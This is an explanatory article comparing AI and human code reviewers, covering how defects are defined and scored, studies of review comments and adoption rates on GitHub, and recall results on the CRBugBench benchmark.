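# How AI Reviewers Compare with Human Reviewers at Finding Defects in Code and Documents

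## What counts as a defect, and how is a reviewer scored?

Code review is the practice of having someone other than the author read a change to a program before it joins the main code base. Peer review is a similar practice for papers in scientific journals. For decades, only people did this work. Large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can write prose and code, now do some of both, and already do a large share of code review. Of 2,590 developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 93% had seen an AI review bot comment on changes they review, and 82% had used AI for review themselves.

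Anyone comparing AI reviewers with human ones has to decide what counts as a defect and who judges whether a reported defect is real. The same reviewer can score well or badly depending on these choices.

### How a review works

On GitHub, a code-hosting site, a developer proposes a change by opening a pull request. Reviewers see the diff (the lines added, removed or altered) and write comments on it, often tied to a particular line. Each reviewer then picks one of the three decisions in GitHub's *Pull request reviews*: comment without a verdict, approve, or request changes. The author answers, revises the code and submits it again. Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014), in *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, call one submission and its review a round. A simple change may need only one, and there is no limit on the number of rounds. Large companies use a similar process. In *Critique*,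 Google's own review tool, automatic analysers check a change before the author sends it to a colleague, and a reviewer's comment counts as unresolved by default. The author may commit the change after a reviewer has accepted it as "looks good to me" and the author has resolved every comment.

A review comment is a note on one point in the change. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one from python-telegram-bot, a library for writing chat bots. The pull request added a check meant to reject malformed keyboard layouts. A reviewer pointed out that the check looked inside the first row before confirming that the row was a list, so some malformed layouts would cause an error instead of being rejected.

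Papers go through a slower process with fewer exchanges. Under Springer's *Peer Review Policy, Process and Guidance*, an editor first decides whether a manuscript merits review and then usually consults at least two independent experts, who write full reports rather than line comments. Springer asks them whether the paper has flaws that should prevent publication, whether the statistics are appropriate, whether the conclusions hold, whether the abstract is clear, and whether the references are fair. The editor weighs the reports and may overrule them. One report can contain a dozen criticisms of very different importance, so a researcher has to split it up before experts can rate each criticism. Springer asks reviewers not to upload manuscripts into generative AI tools, and the Royal Society's *Peer review, editorial standards and processes* prohibits referees from entering manuscript details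 into them.

### Defects, maintainability issues and false alarms

"Defect" has no settled meaning in this literature. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, found that some writers use the word only for problems that make a program fail when it runs, others for any incorrect code, whether or not it causes a failure, and others for any deviation from quality. Mäntylä and Lassenius used the broadest definition and divided defects into two types. Functional defects may cause the system to fail when the code runs, while evolvability defects make the code less compliant with standards, more error-prone, or harder to modify, extend or understand.

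It is clearer to keep "defect" for the functional kind and to call the other kind a maintainability issue. A wrong condition in an if-statement is a defect, while misleading variable names, duplicated functions and missing explanations are maintainability issues, the more minor of which are called "style". Similarly, a document has a defect when it states something false or unsupported. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) gives the example of an instruction file for coding agents that required a version of the Go programming language that did not yet exist. A clumsy heading in the same file would be a maintainability issue.

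Maintainability defects can be important. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment with two programs that did the same thing but were structured differently. Adding a feature took 28% longer in the worse-structured program, and fixing an error took 36% longer. Severity, the harm a problem would do if left in place, is separate from the type of defect, so a bug in rarely used code can be less severe than a tangled design.

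Nitpicks also need to be distinguished from hallucinated defects. A nitpick is correct but too minor to be worth the author's time. Google advises its reviewers to mark such comments "Nit", meaning "Technically you should do it, but it won't hugely impact things." A hallucinated defect is one that does not exist. *HalluJudge* (2026), a study of AI comments on projects at the software company Atlassian, uses the term for comments with no grounding in the actual code. An example would be a warning about an empty value that an earlier line already rules out. An author can dismiss a nitpick at a glance, but has to reread the code to be sure that a hallucinated defect is not there.

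### What human reviewers find

Most of the defects that human reviewers report also concern maintainability. Mäntylä sat in on nine reviews at a company that makes engineering-design software and collected the results of 23 reviews by students. The company reviewers reported 388 defects in the broad sense and the students 371, and 75% of these left the program's visible behaviour unchanged. Without the false positives, the maintainability share was 77% in the company and 85% among the students. In the company, 55% of the maintainability issues concerned the structure of the code, about a third concerned names and comments, and only about a tenth concerned layout such as indentation and blank lines.

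Beller and colleagues checked the result by classifying more than 1,400 changes made during review in two open-source projects, ConQAT (a toolkit for monitoring software quality) and GROMACS (a program that simulates molecules). Between 69% and 81% of the changes, depending on the sample, concerned maintainability. Both teams put doubtful cases in the functional class, so the three-quarters figure is, if anything, a little low.

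Later writers often restate this as a fact about comments; Yang, He and Zhou, for example, put maintainability at roughly 75% of comments. But one of the original studies counted problems that a review team had found, and the other counted edits to the code. The difference matters because many review comments report no problem at all. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) sorted 570 comments from 200 discussion threads at Microsoft into nine categories. The largest was code improvement, with 165 comments (29%), split almost evenly between better coding practice, unused code and readability. The second largest was understanding, which covered questions about what a change was for and the answers to them. Defects came fourth, with 78 comments (14%), of which 65 concerned fairly simple logic errors and only 5 concerned security. Code improvements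 outnumbered defects by about two to one, and more than half of all the comments were neither.

The shortage of bug reports in code reviews surprised programmers. Of the 873 whom Bacchelli and Bird surveyed, 44% named finding defects as their main reason for reviewing. The programmers also valued code improvement, alternative solutions, knowledge transfer, team awareness and shared ownership of the code, which a count of bugs leaves out. Bacchelli and Bird explain the shortage by arguing that reviewers often do not understand the change well enough. Respondents rated finding defects as the task that requires the most understanding, and several interviewees admitted that colleagues comment on formatting because it is easy.

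Human comments are not always useful either. *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, by Bosu, Greiler and Bird, found that 34.5% of review comments at Microsoft were not useful, according to *Exploring the Advances in Identifying Useful Code Review Comments* (2023). Turzo and Bosu report that code authors in earlier studies marked 20% to 44% of code reviews as not useful. An AI reviewer would roughly match Microsoft's engineers on this measure if a third of its comments were not useful.

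### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose that a pull request contains 10 known bugs. Reviewer A writes 10 comments, of which 4 describe a known bug. Reviewer B writes 40, of which 7 do. Assume that no two comments describe the same bug. Three numbers summarise each performance:

- Precision = matching comments ÷ all comments written.
- Recall = known bugs reported ÷ all known bugs.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

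F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low unless both are reasonably high. Reviewer A has 40% precision and 40% recall, which gives an F1 of 0.40. Reviewer B finds far more of the bugs, with 70% recall, but its precision is 17.5%, which gives it a lower F1 of 0.28.

Now suppose someone reads B's 33 unmatched comments and finds that 13 describe real bugs nobody had recorded. B's true precision is 20 out of 40, or 50%. The list of bugs also grows from 10 to 23, which lowers A's recall if A reported none of the new ones.

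| Reviewer and list of bugs | Comments | Matches | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 10 known bugs | 10 | 4 | 40% | 40% | 0.40 |
| B, 10 known bugs | 40 | 7 | 17.5% | 70% | 0.28 |
| A, 23 known bugs | 10 | 4 | 40% | 17% | 0.24 |
| B, 23 known bugs | 40 | 20 | 50% | 87% | 0.63 |

The ranking has reversed, although neither reviewer's comments have changed. An incomplete list of known bugs lowers the score most for a reviewer who makes many comments and is often right, so low precision against such a list is weak evidence of false alarms.

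*CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) deals with part of the problem by sorting comments into bug hits, valid suggestions and noise. Its usefulness rate is the share of comments in the first two classes. If 12 of B's last 20 comments were sound maintainability remarks and the other 8 were wrong, B's usefulness rate would be 80%, compared with a measured precision of 17.5%. However, the noise class includes both insignificant and factually incorrect comments, so it doesn't separate nitpicks from hallucinated defects.

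People also stop reading before the end of a review, so recall@k counts only the reviewer's k top-ranked comments. If only 3 of B's 7 matches were among its top 10 comments, B's recall@10 would be 30%, below A's 40%. None of these formulas gives extra weight to severe bugs unless the researcher builds severity into the list of defects or the ranking of comments.

### Four ways to decide what is real

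The easiest list of known problems to get is the record of comments people wrote on old pull requests. A researcher gives an AI reviewer the same change and counts how many of the human comments it reproduces. This method assumes that the humans found every problem and that all their comments were right. An AI reviewer therefore loses precision when it reports a bug they overlooked, while the humans' recall against their own comments is 100% by construction. Many of the comments also aren't about bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the benchmark CRBugBench, sampled 8,639 human review threads and used a language model to remove everything that was not a bug or that the discussion had cleared up, which left 865. Careful checking can remove wrong comments, but it cannot add problems that no human raised. Yang, He and Zhou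 tested each human concern against what the author later did, how the discussion went and whether the claim was true, and dropped 25 of 1,987.

Scoring reviews by their wording can also miss agreement between reviewers. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, raised the same concern about the keyboard check as the human reviewer did, in different words. Zhang and colleagues compared the two comments with BLEU-4, an older measure based on shared runs of up to four words, and the score was 0 out of 100. Their own benchmark, c-CRAB, instead turns the human comment into a test. Another AI system revises the code to follow the review being scored, and the revised code must pass the test.

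Planted defects avoid the dependence on old comments. Someone inserts errors into a program or a paper and records where they are, and people and AI systems then review the same material under the same conditions. Recall is the share of planted errors a reviewer finds, and the way the list was made favors neither side. Pereira and colleagues object that synthetic or small-scale problems miss the complexity of large code bases, where a bug may depend on several files at once. Whoever plants the errors also chooses their kind, and errors that are easy to insert may be easy to spot. The original work may also contain errors that aren't on the list, so measuring precision still requires a person to check what reviewers report.

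Defects that people confirmed later are real by definition. To find them, Pereira and colleagues start with SWE-bench, a collection of GitHub problem reports and the changes that fixed them. They use the project's history to trace the lines each fix removed to the pull request that introduced them, then ask a language model whether a reviewer could reasonably have caught the bug at that point. CRBugBench uses a similar method for some of its bugs. This tracing can wrongly attribute an existing bug to a later cleanup that only touched the line. Yang, He and colleagues filtered for this, and judged 37 of 40 randomly chosen bugs from their final set to be valid.

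Lists of known bugs bias comparisons between AI and human reviewers. The original reviewers have zero recall on a list of bugs that escaped review, because they missed them all, and 100% recall on a list of bugs they caught. An AI reviewer's score on either list shows how many of the known bugs it would have reported, but not whether it beats a person. These lists are also short. With one known bug per pull request, a reviewer who writes five different comments will normally get at most 20% precision, however good the other four are. This is a strong reason to prefer recall@k on such benchmarks.

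The remaining way to score a reviewer is by how the author responds to the comments, which companies can measure on live work. According to *Predicting Usefulness of Code Review Comments using Textual Features and Developer Experience* (2018), developers at Microsoft regarded a comment as useful if it triggered a code change within one to ten lines of it. The adoption rate, the share of suggestions that the author accepts, can be measured without a list of bugs. But it depends on the team as well as on the comments. Beller and colleagues found that authors in ConQAT acted on more than 90% of review suggestions, and authors in GROMACS on 65%. They also found that 10% to 22% of the changes made during review were not responses to comments, so a measure that looks only for nearby edits could credit some of these to the reviewer. The adoption rate probably also favors small suggestions, since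 an author can accept a new variable name in seconds but may put off fixing a design flaw for months.

A genuine attempt to address a review comment may still leave the defect in place. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, describes a function that should reject every quantity that is not positive. A reviewer notices that it accepts −3, and the author blocks negative numbers, but the function still accepts zero. Alenezi then built artificial histories of small Python programs and tested a rule that treats a comment as resolved once the lines it refers to have changed. The rule marked the problem as resolved in 72.9% of the cases where it was still present. Because the programs were artificial, this figure shows how badly the rule can fail, but not how often it fails on real projects.

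### Language models as judges

Most of these measures require someone to decide whether two differently worded comments describe the same bug. With thousands of comments to compare, researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that is given the known defect and the reviewer's comment and decides whether they match. Judges do well on that narrow question. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a judge agreed with two security researchers on 48 of 50 findings and wrongly rejected a match in the other two. Yang, He and colleagues used the majority vote of three models from different companies, which agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.89 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), though on only 40 samples.

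LLM judges become less dependable as the question gets broader. Zhang and colleagues describe a human reviewer who wanted to remove a length limit on a database field and an AI reviewer that suggested raising or documenting it. An LLM judge counted these as the same concern, although only the human's fix removes the problem. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, had judges choose the better of two pieces of code and varied only the wording around them. On tests written by AI, a distracting cue in the prompt cut one GPT-based judge's accuracy from 77% to 63%. Deciding whether a comment is true without a list to check it against is harder still. The system in *HalluJudge* detected ungrounded comments with an F1 of 0.85, but on average only 67% of its assessments agreed with what Atlassian's developers preferred in daily use.

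## How do AI and human comments differ on real pull requests?

The largest comparison of AI and human reviews in open-source projects on GitHub is *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026). It covers 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects, dating from 2022 to November 2025. A conversation is a comment on a block of changed lines, plus any replies. Each project had at least 100 pull requests that an AI had reviewed, so the sample includes only projects that chose to use these tools.

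GitHub records whether an account is a person or a bot, but not whether a bot is an AI. Zhong and colleagues therefore checked each bot's website and documentation, and found 16 AI code reviewers. They counted a bot's comments only from the day its maker announced that it could work as an agent, able to plan a review and interact with the development environment. For GitHub Copilot, that was May 19, 2025. AI reviewers opened 155,397 of the conversations, nearly all about code from human accounts, and people opened the other 123,393.

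Every comment posted from a human account counted as human, even if an AI had drafted it. Posting AI-drafted comments may be common. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 996 developers answered a question about this. Of these, 46% said they had an AI generate review comments and chose which to post, and 39% said they edited the AI's comments before posting them. Those developers work at one large company and answered in the summer of 2026, so the share in Zhong's open-source data could be much lower. Any AI-drafted comments counted as human would make the AI and human comments look more alike than they are.

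### What the comments are about

Zhong and colleagues sorted comments into the nine categories that Bacchelli and Bird had developed at Microsoft. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, assigned the opening comment of each conversation to one category and rated its own confidence, and the team dropped the 3.6% of conversations with low ratings. One of the researchers labelled 383 comments by hand and agreed with the model at a kappa of 0.85. The labels record only a comment's topic, so a false report of a crash counts as "defect detection" just as a correct report does.

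Over 95% of the AI comments were about code improvement or defects. People also wrote mostly about code improvement (49% to 55% of their comments), but much of the rest was conversation. In 31% of their opening comments on human-written code, people were trying to understand the change, as in "Why are we removing the MockTokenCredential in playback?" In another 4% to 6%, they shared knowledge, for example by pointing to an existing file that showed how the project handles releases. That leaves at most about 16% of human comments for defects, tests and everything else, which fits the 14% for defects that Bacchelli and Bird found in 2013.

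A question can also uncover a bug, so a count of "defect" comments understates what people find. One developer interviewed for *Level Up!* often asks code authors whether they meant to do something, and said "often the answer is no". AI reviewers rarely ask such questions. On human-written code, 87.7% of their comments named a weakness and proposed a fix without a question, compared with 31.3% of human comments.

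AI comments were also harder to read. They averaged 43 to 44 on a standard reading-ease scale from 0 to 100, while human comments averaged 67 to 73. Long words and sentences lower the score. Comments full of function names probably score badly on a scale designed for ordinary prose, but the gap is large and held whether a person or an AI had written the code.

### The mix of defects and style varies by product

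About 40% of AI comments concerned defects, but the share varied widely between products. Zhong and colleagues drew 383 comments at random from each of seven AI reviewers. For six of them, code improvement was the most common topic, making up 49% to 62% of comments. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, raised defects in only 20% of its comments, while Cursor, an AI code editor with its own review bot, did so in 99%. Cursor also pointed out a weakness without proposing a fix in 86.4% of its comments, compared with 4.6% for AI reviewers overall.

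Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, found a similar split in 54,713 comments that Copilot, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex left in 341 Python projects. Among the comments that developers later marked as resolved, functional defects made up 88.6% for Codex, 88.0% for Cursor and 18.1% for Copilot. Copilot's resolved comments more often suggested another approach (21.8%) or concerned documentation (19.8%). These shares leave out unresolved comments, but including them would not remove the difference between Copilot and Cursor. Defects would make up at most 40% of all Copilot's comments, even if every unresolved one concerned a defect, and at least 59% of Cursor's, even if no unresolved one did.

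Whether AI reviewers appear to comment mostly on style or mostly on bugs therefore depends on which products are in the sample. Neither team could see the product versions or the instructions behind the comments, so neither could tell how much of the difference comes from the underlying models and how much from what each company told its reviewer to report.

People rarely aim their ready-made code changes at defects. On GitHub, a reviewer can put replacement code in a comment, and the author can apply it directly. AI reviewers did this in 56.6% of the conversations they opened and people in 20.8%. Zhong and colleagues sorted these suggestions by topic and checked how many the authors adopted:

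| Topic | Human suggestions | Adopted | AI suggestions | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code improvement | 20,166 | 59.2% | 53,501 | 16.8% |
| Defects | 616 | 53.7% | 33,019 | 16.7% |
| Knowledge transfer | 2,038 | 75.8% | too few | – |
| Understanding | 1,354 | 51.0% | too few | – |
| Testing | too few | – | 833 | 7.6% |
| All, including other topics | 25,673 | 56.5% | 88,011 | 16.6% |

Only 2.4% of the human suggestions concerned defects, compared with 37.5% of the AI suggestions. In older studies of human review, about a quarter of reported problems concerned behaviour. The human figure here is probably much lower because the suggestions consist of replacement code. That format suits a better name or a tidier line, but someone who spots a logic error may find it easier to describe the error and let the author fix it. The table is therefore good evidence that AI reviewers attach code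 to far more defect reports than people do, but weak evidence that people overlook defects.

### The same changes, different comments

Two reviewers can write about the same topics without finding the same problems. Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) tested this in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, using 179 pull requests from Java and Python projects. They read 739 human review comments and kept the 447 that recommended a change. Then they gave ChatGPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023, each file that a person had commented on and its diff, and asked it to list any issues.

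ChatGPT wrote 1,290 comments but made only 45 of the 447 points that human reviewers raised (10%). For another 58, it found the same type of problem in the same place but proposed a different solution or stayed vague, which raises the overlap to 23%. The rate was low for every broad type of comment, including 8% for refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does). ChatGPT also missed every faulty if-condition that people had corrected. For three types of problem that it always missed, the researchers wrote new prompts that told it what to look for, but it still answered "ok" each time.

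The researchers sampled 292 of the 1,189 AI comments that matched no human comment and felt able to judge 269 of them. They rated 115 (43%) as meaningful, 68 (25%) as not meaningful, and 86 (32%) as generic, for example asking the author to double-check the change. One of the meaningful comments caught a bug that human reviewers had missed in Certbot, a tool that manages website security certificates. The new code shortened two lists of domains if they grew too long, but it stored the shortened list of failed domains in the variable for renewed ones.

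If the sample is representative, the unmatched comments contained about 470 meaningful points, roughly as many as the human reviewers made. However, the researchers judged the comments themselves instead of asking the projects' developers, and a "meaningful" comment only had to merit consideration, so many of these points may be nitpicks. The study also does not report how often a second human reviewer would have repeated the first one's points, so the 10% overlap shows that ChatGPT could not replace these reviewers, but not that the overlap was unusually low.

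Crupi and colleagues suspected that ChatGPT lacked context, so they repeated the test with the pull request's description, all the changed files and as many imported files as would fit. The overlap with human comments fell to 4%. ChatGPT found nothing to criticise in 56% of the pull requests, up from 4%, and the share of its unmatched comments that were meaningful dropped to 31%. The study tested one old model, and newer ones may use long inputs better.

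### How often authors act on the comments

Zhong's study counted a suggestion as adopted only if a later commit changed the exact line it addressed, the new code was closer to the suggestion than to the original, and the change survived until the pull request was merged. By this standard, developers adopted 56.5% of human suggestions and 16.6% of AI suggestions.

AI comments also start few discussions. Between 85% and 87% of the conversations that AI reviewers opened ended after the first comment, while 48.9% of those between people went through several rounds. An author may fix the code without replying, though. When an AI reviewed human-written code, 24.5% of conversations ended in a related change straight after its comment, compared with 47.6% when a person reviewed it. That leaves roughly 60% of AI comments with neither a reply nor a related change. Developers may still have read some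 of these carefully. *Level Up!* asked 1,202 developers about AI comments on pull requests they review, and 89% had checked whether the comments were valid, while only 4% mostly ignored them.

The gap was wider for an earlier generation of tools. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) studied AI reviewers that run as GitHub Actions, GitHub's built-in automation scripts. Four of the 16 most popular ones had left enough comments to analyse, and all four used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The team collected 4,486 of their comments and 1,166 human comments from the same 51 projects and period. One language model decided whether each comment made a specific, actionable point, and another compared the reviewed file with the merged version to see whether the code's author had addressed it. On 150 human-labelled comments, this method identified the ones acted on with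 91.5% accuracy.

Pull request authors acted on 60% of the human comments and between 0.9% and 19.2% of the AI comments, depending on the tool. In their discussion, Sun and colleagues describe these as shares of "valid" comments, meaning specific and actionable ones, but they calculated them from all comments, including praise and vague advice. Based on their counts, among valid comments with a clear outcome, pull request authors acted on about 79% of those from people and 9.2% of those from AI tools. Vagueness therefore does not explain the gap, which is wider when vague comments are excluded.

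Two further studies have no human comparison but show how much the result depends on the measure. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined replies to CodeRabbit, the most installed code review app on GitHub's marketplace, in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments they replied to, discussed 7.3% and rejected 56.3%. But they replied to only 31,073 of 332,693 comments, about 9%, so the study does not cover developers who fixed a problem without replying. Cynthia and colleagues counted a comment as resolved if someone had marked its thread as resolved on GitHub, and found rates of 72.9% for Copilot, 67.2% for Cursor and 54.8% for Codex.

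| Study | AI reviewers | What counted as success | AI | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Four GitHub Actions | Later changes to the file dealt with the comment | 0.9–19.2% | 60% |
| Zhong and colleagues | 16 review bots | The suggested code reached the merged version | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Zhong and colleagues | 16 review bots | A related change followed without further discussion | 24.5% | 47.6% |
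| Lin and colleagues | CodeRabbit | The developer's reply accepted the comment | 36.4% | – |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Copilot, Cursor, Codex | Someone marked the thread as resolved | 54.8–72.9% | – |

The AI figures are higher when the measure is easier to satisfy. Adopting a suggestion requires a specific edit, while resolving a thread takes one click. The products and projects also differ, so the table is not a reliable ranking of tools, and Copilot's 72.9% is not comparable with the 56.5% for human suggestions.

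### Why authors turned AI suggestions down

Zhong and colleagues sampled 383 AI suggestions that authors had not adopted but that someone had answered. GPT-4.1-mini proposed a reason for each, and a researcher reviewed and finalised the labels. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

- 110 (28.7%) were incorrect or would have broken the code.
- 92 (24.0%) led the developer to apply a different fix.
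- 63 (16.4%) were unnecessary, or the code already handled the problem.
- 43 (11.2%) drew a reply that the issue was fixed, though no matching commit existed.
- 39 (10.2%) conflicted with the developer's preferred implementation or style.

The developers had postponed most of the rest. In the 135 cases where they used a different fix or reported the issue as fixed, they seem to have accepted the problem and rejected only the suggested code. A strict adoption rate counts all of these as failures. If the 383 were typical of all unadopted suggestions, about 24% of AI suggestions would be incorrect and another 14% unnecessary, together far less than the 83% that authors did not adopt. But suggestions that draw a reply are unusual, and nobody has checked the much larger number that got no reply.

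Developers' replies to CodeRabbit suggest a similar error rate and show that it varies by topic. In Lin's data, developers rejected 35.8% of functional comments as invalid, compared with 25.1% of maintainability comments. They were more likely to reject a maintainability comment because the advice did not fit the project's practices (31.6% of these comments), so the overall rejection rates were almost the same, at 56.2% for functional comments and 56.7% for maintainability comments. A product that reports mostly defects may therefore raise more false alarms than one that reports mostly style.

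Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of AI comments that had stayed unresolved. In 112 of them, the developer explained that the code was intentional. In one, the AI had flagged an alert that was slow to disappear, and the developer replied that this was the desired behaviour. Another 67 comments were incorrect, including 4 in which the AI made up something about the code. In 12 cases the code already contained the fix. Experienced contributors wrote 81 of the 112 replies about intentional design, but they were no more likely than others to report an incorrect comment. A reviewer that sees mainly the code may lack the project knowledge needed to recognise a deliberate choice.

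### What the adoption rate measures

In Zhong's data, developers adopted 16.7% of the AI's defect suggestions and 16.8% of its code improvements, although a false claim about a bug is a very different mistake from an unwelcome style change. The human rates for these two topics were also close to each other, and about 40 percentage points higher. If adoption mostly reflected whether suggestions were correct, one would expect it to vary with their difficulty. Something common to all kinds of AI suggestions seems to lower the rate, which could be their general quality or the way people treat comments from a bot.

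Trust is one possible explanation. In Sun's data, authors with at most 30 earlier commits to the project acted on 16.1% of valid AI comments, and those with more than 1,013 acted on 3.3%. The rate for human comments fell much less proportionally, from 80.1% to 60.7%, though the second figure is based on only 28 comments. New contributors may make more mistakes that an AI can catch, or they may be less willing to overrule it. The data fit both explanations, and under either one, the same reviewer would get a different score in a project with more experienced authors.

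Politeness probably makes authors more likely to act on human comments. An author who ignores a colleague's comment may not get that colleague's approval and still has to work with them, but ignoring a bot has neither consequence. An author may also accept a human nitpick they think is pointless because making the edit is quicker than arguing. None of these studies measured this effect, though the interviews for *Level Up!* suggest that social pressure does differ. One reviewer described being able to tell an author that "it's the AI that's complaining about your code, it's not me".

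Authors can act on a smaller share of comments when there are more of them, even if every comment is right. In Sun's study, authors acted on 12.8% of valid comments from ChatGPT-CodeReview, the most widely used tool, when a developer had requested the review, and 6.8% when the tool ran automatically. The extra reviews may have tired people out, or developers may have requested reviews mainly for changes that needed them. The way a tool delivers its comments matters too. Among tools using GPT-4, authors acted on 25.8% of valid comments from one that attached each comment to specific lines, and 1.1% of those from another that posted general comments covering several files.

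Duplicate comments make one decision by the author count several times. Of the 16 tools that Sun and colleagues examined, 11 reviewed the whole pull request again on every run, so they could repeat a point after each new commit. Suppose a tool makes the same correct comment three times. A comparison with the merged code counts three successes if the author eventually fixes the problem and three failures if not. A reviewer that remembers its earlier comments would get only one success or one failure. Repeats can also reach authors after they have fixed the problem, when the comment is no longer needed.

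The status of a thread on GitHub is an even less reliable guide. In 114 of the 470 unresolved discussions that Cynthia and colleagues read, the developer had accepted the comment without closing the thread. As they acknowledge, someone may also close a thread to clear the page before merging, whether or not the problem is gone. The researchers also tried to predict which comments developers would find useful from features such as length, clarity and the presence of suggested code. Their model did little better than chance, scoring 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A thread's status apparently depends in large part on things other than the comment itself.

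Alenezi describes some of the ways that measures based on changed lines can go wrong. An author may correctly repair a problem by moving the check into a separate helper function, and a rule based on the original lines can score that repair wrongly. A later edit to the helper can also bring the defect back without changing the lines the comment refers to. In Alenezi's artificial revision histories, the changed-lines rule caught only 5% of the cases in which a repaired defect returned. Zhong requires a change to survive until the merge, which rules out changes the author undoes but not changes defeated by an edit elsewhere.

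An adopted suggestion may not improve the code, either. Zhong and colleagues measured source files before and after 8,985 adopted suggestions. AI suggestions added 0.24 lines of code on average and human ones 0.09. Total cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through the code, rose by 0.04 after AI suggestions and fell by 0.06 after human ones. The researchers therefore advise care with AI suggestions. But these changes are small, and AI suggestions concern defects far more often than human ones do. Repairing a defect often means adding a check, which makes the code longer and adds a path, so some of the extra complexity may come from correct repairs.

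## Who finds more of the bugs that are known to be there?

Whether an author acts on a review comment depends on the author's trust and habits as well as on the comment. Testing reviewers on known bugs avoids this problem by checking only whether they name each bug. CRBugBench, a benchmark that Yang, He and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University published in October 2026, is especially useful for comparing people with AI because human reviewers caught half of its public bugs and missed the rest.

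### Where CRBugBench's bugs come from

Yang, He and colleagues started with popular, long-running GitHub projects in five programming languages and picked one project per application area in each language, 106 in all. To find bugs that people caught before the code was merged, they:

1. collected 1,436,120 review threads from 304,601 merged pull requests;
2. dropped very short threads, threads that a bot or the code's own author had started, and threads whose advice the author had rejected, among others, which left 472,039;
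3. sampled about 90 threads per project, spread across the project's history, and used a language model to filter them down to 865 bugs.

To find escaped bugs, they worked backwards from later repairs:

1. They collected merged pull requests whose title or label mentioned a fix, and kept the 57,725 that closed a properly described problem report.
2. They sampled up to 200 of these per project and had a language model remove new features, refactoring, documentation and performance work, which left 10,784.
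3. They traced the lines that each fix changed or deleted to the pull request that had last touched most of them.
4. They kept the 12 clearest matches per project and had Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, check whether those lines had really introduced the bug. After they also dropped vague reports, 689 bugs remained.

The public benchmark uses 500 bugs from each source. For each bug, the AI reviewer gets a working copy of the project and the pull request's title, description and changes. If people caught the bug, the AI gets the version they commented on. If the bug escaped, it gets the last version before the merge. Nobody tells the AI that the code contains a bug. It lists its findings by severity, and three language models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Flash) vote on whether any finding matches the known bug. The three models almost always agreed (kappa 0.95).

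### How many of the bugs AI reviewers found

Yang, He and colleagues ran ten models in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool with its standard review prompt. The main score is recall@5, which counts only a reviewer's top five comments. The table shows seven of the models, and its last two columns average results across the two kinds of bug.

| Model | Bugs people caught | Escaped bugs | Both | Both, top comment only | Comments per review |
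|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% | 42% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% | 39% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% | 37% | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.3% | 47.8% | 55.6% | 36% | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% | 36% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.7% | 33.4% | 44.1% | 30% | 3.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% | 33.0% | 25% | 2.9 |

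The best score rose by 24 percentage points in the five months between Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and Opus 5 (July). If a developer reads only the first comment, the gain is just 6 points. Most of the improvement came from later comments, and Opus 5 writes almost three times as many comments as Opus 4.6. It may write more because it finds more bugs, or because it has a lower threshold for reporting possible bugs.

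On CRBugBench, Opus 5 found 77% of the known bugs within its top ten comments. It made 6.3 comments per review, so roughly one comment in eight matched the known bug. The other seven could be further real bugs, nitpicks or false alarms. CRBugBench measures only recall, so its results don't show which, and nobody checked those comments.

A newer model can miss bugs that an older one found. Yang, He and colleagues measured such regressions at up to 8.9% for some upgrades, but at most 1.2% for Opus 5. A review by Opus 5 cost $2.97 on average and took about ten minutes.

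### What people's 50% means

Human reviewers score 50% on the same 1,000 bugs only because the researchers built the sample from 500 bugs that the original reviewers caught and 500 that they missed. The score is therefore not evidence that human review catches half of all bugs, or that Opus 5 beats people by 22 points.

A different mix of bugs would change the result. If people caught a share *h* of the bugs on the list, Opus 5's expected score is 0.796*h* + 0.642(1 − *h*). With *h* at 50%, this gives the reported 71.9%. With *h* at 80%, Opus 5 would score 76.5% and people 80%. The scores would be equal at an *h* of about 76%. Yang, He and colleagues say that their pipeline produced nearly equal numbers of caught and missed bugs, and that the balance would shift in projects with more or less thorough reviews. However, the caught and missed bugs went through different samples and filters,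 so their near-equal numbers are weak evidence about how many bugs human review catches.

The figure of 82.1% for people and AI together is also a calculation, because nobody ran a joint review. It counts all 500 of the bugs that people caught and the 64.2% that Opus 5 found of the 500 that escaped. The calculation assumes that people would still catch the same bugs with an AI's comments in front of them, and that authors would recognise and fix every bug the AI named.

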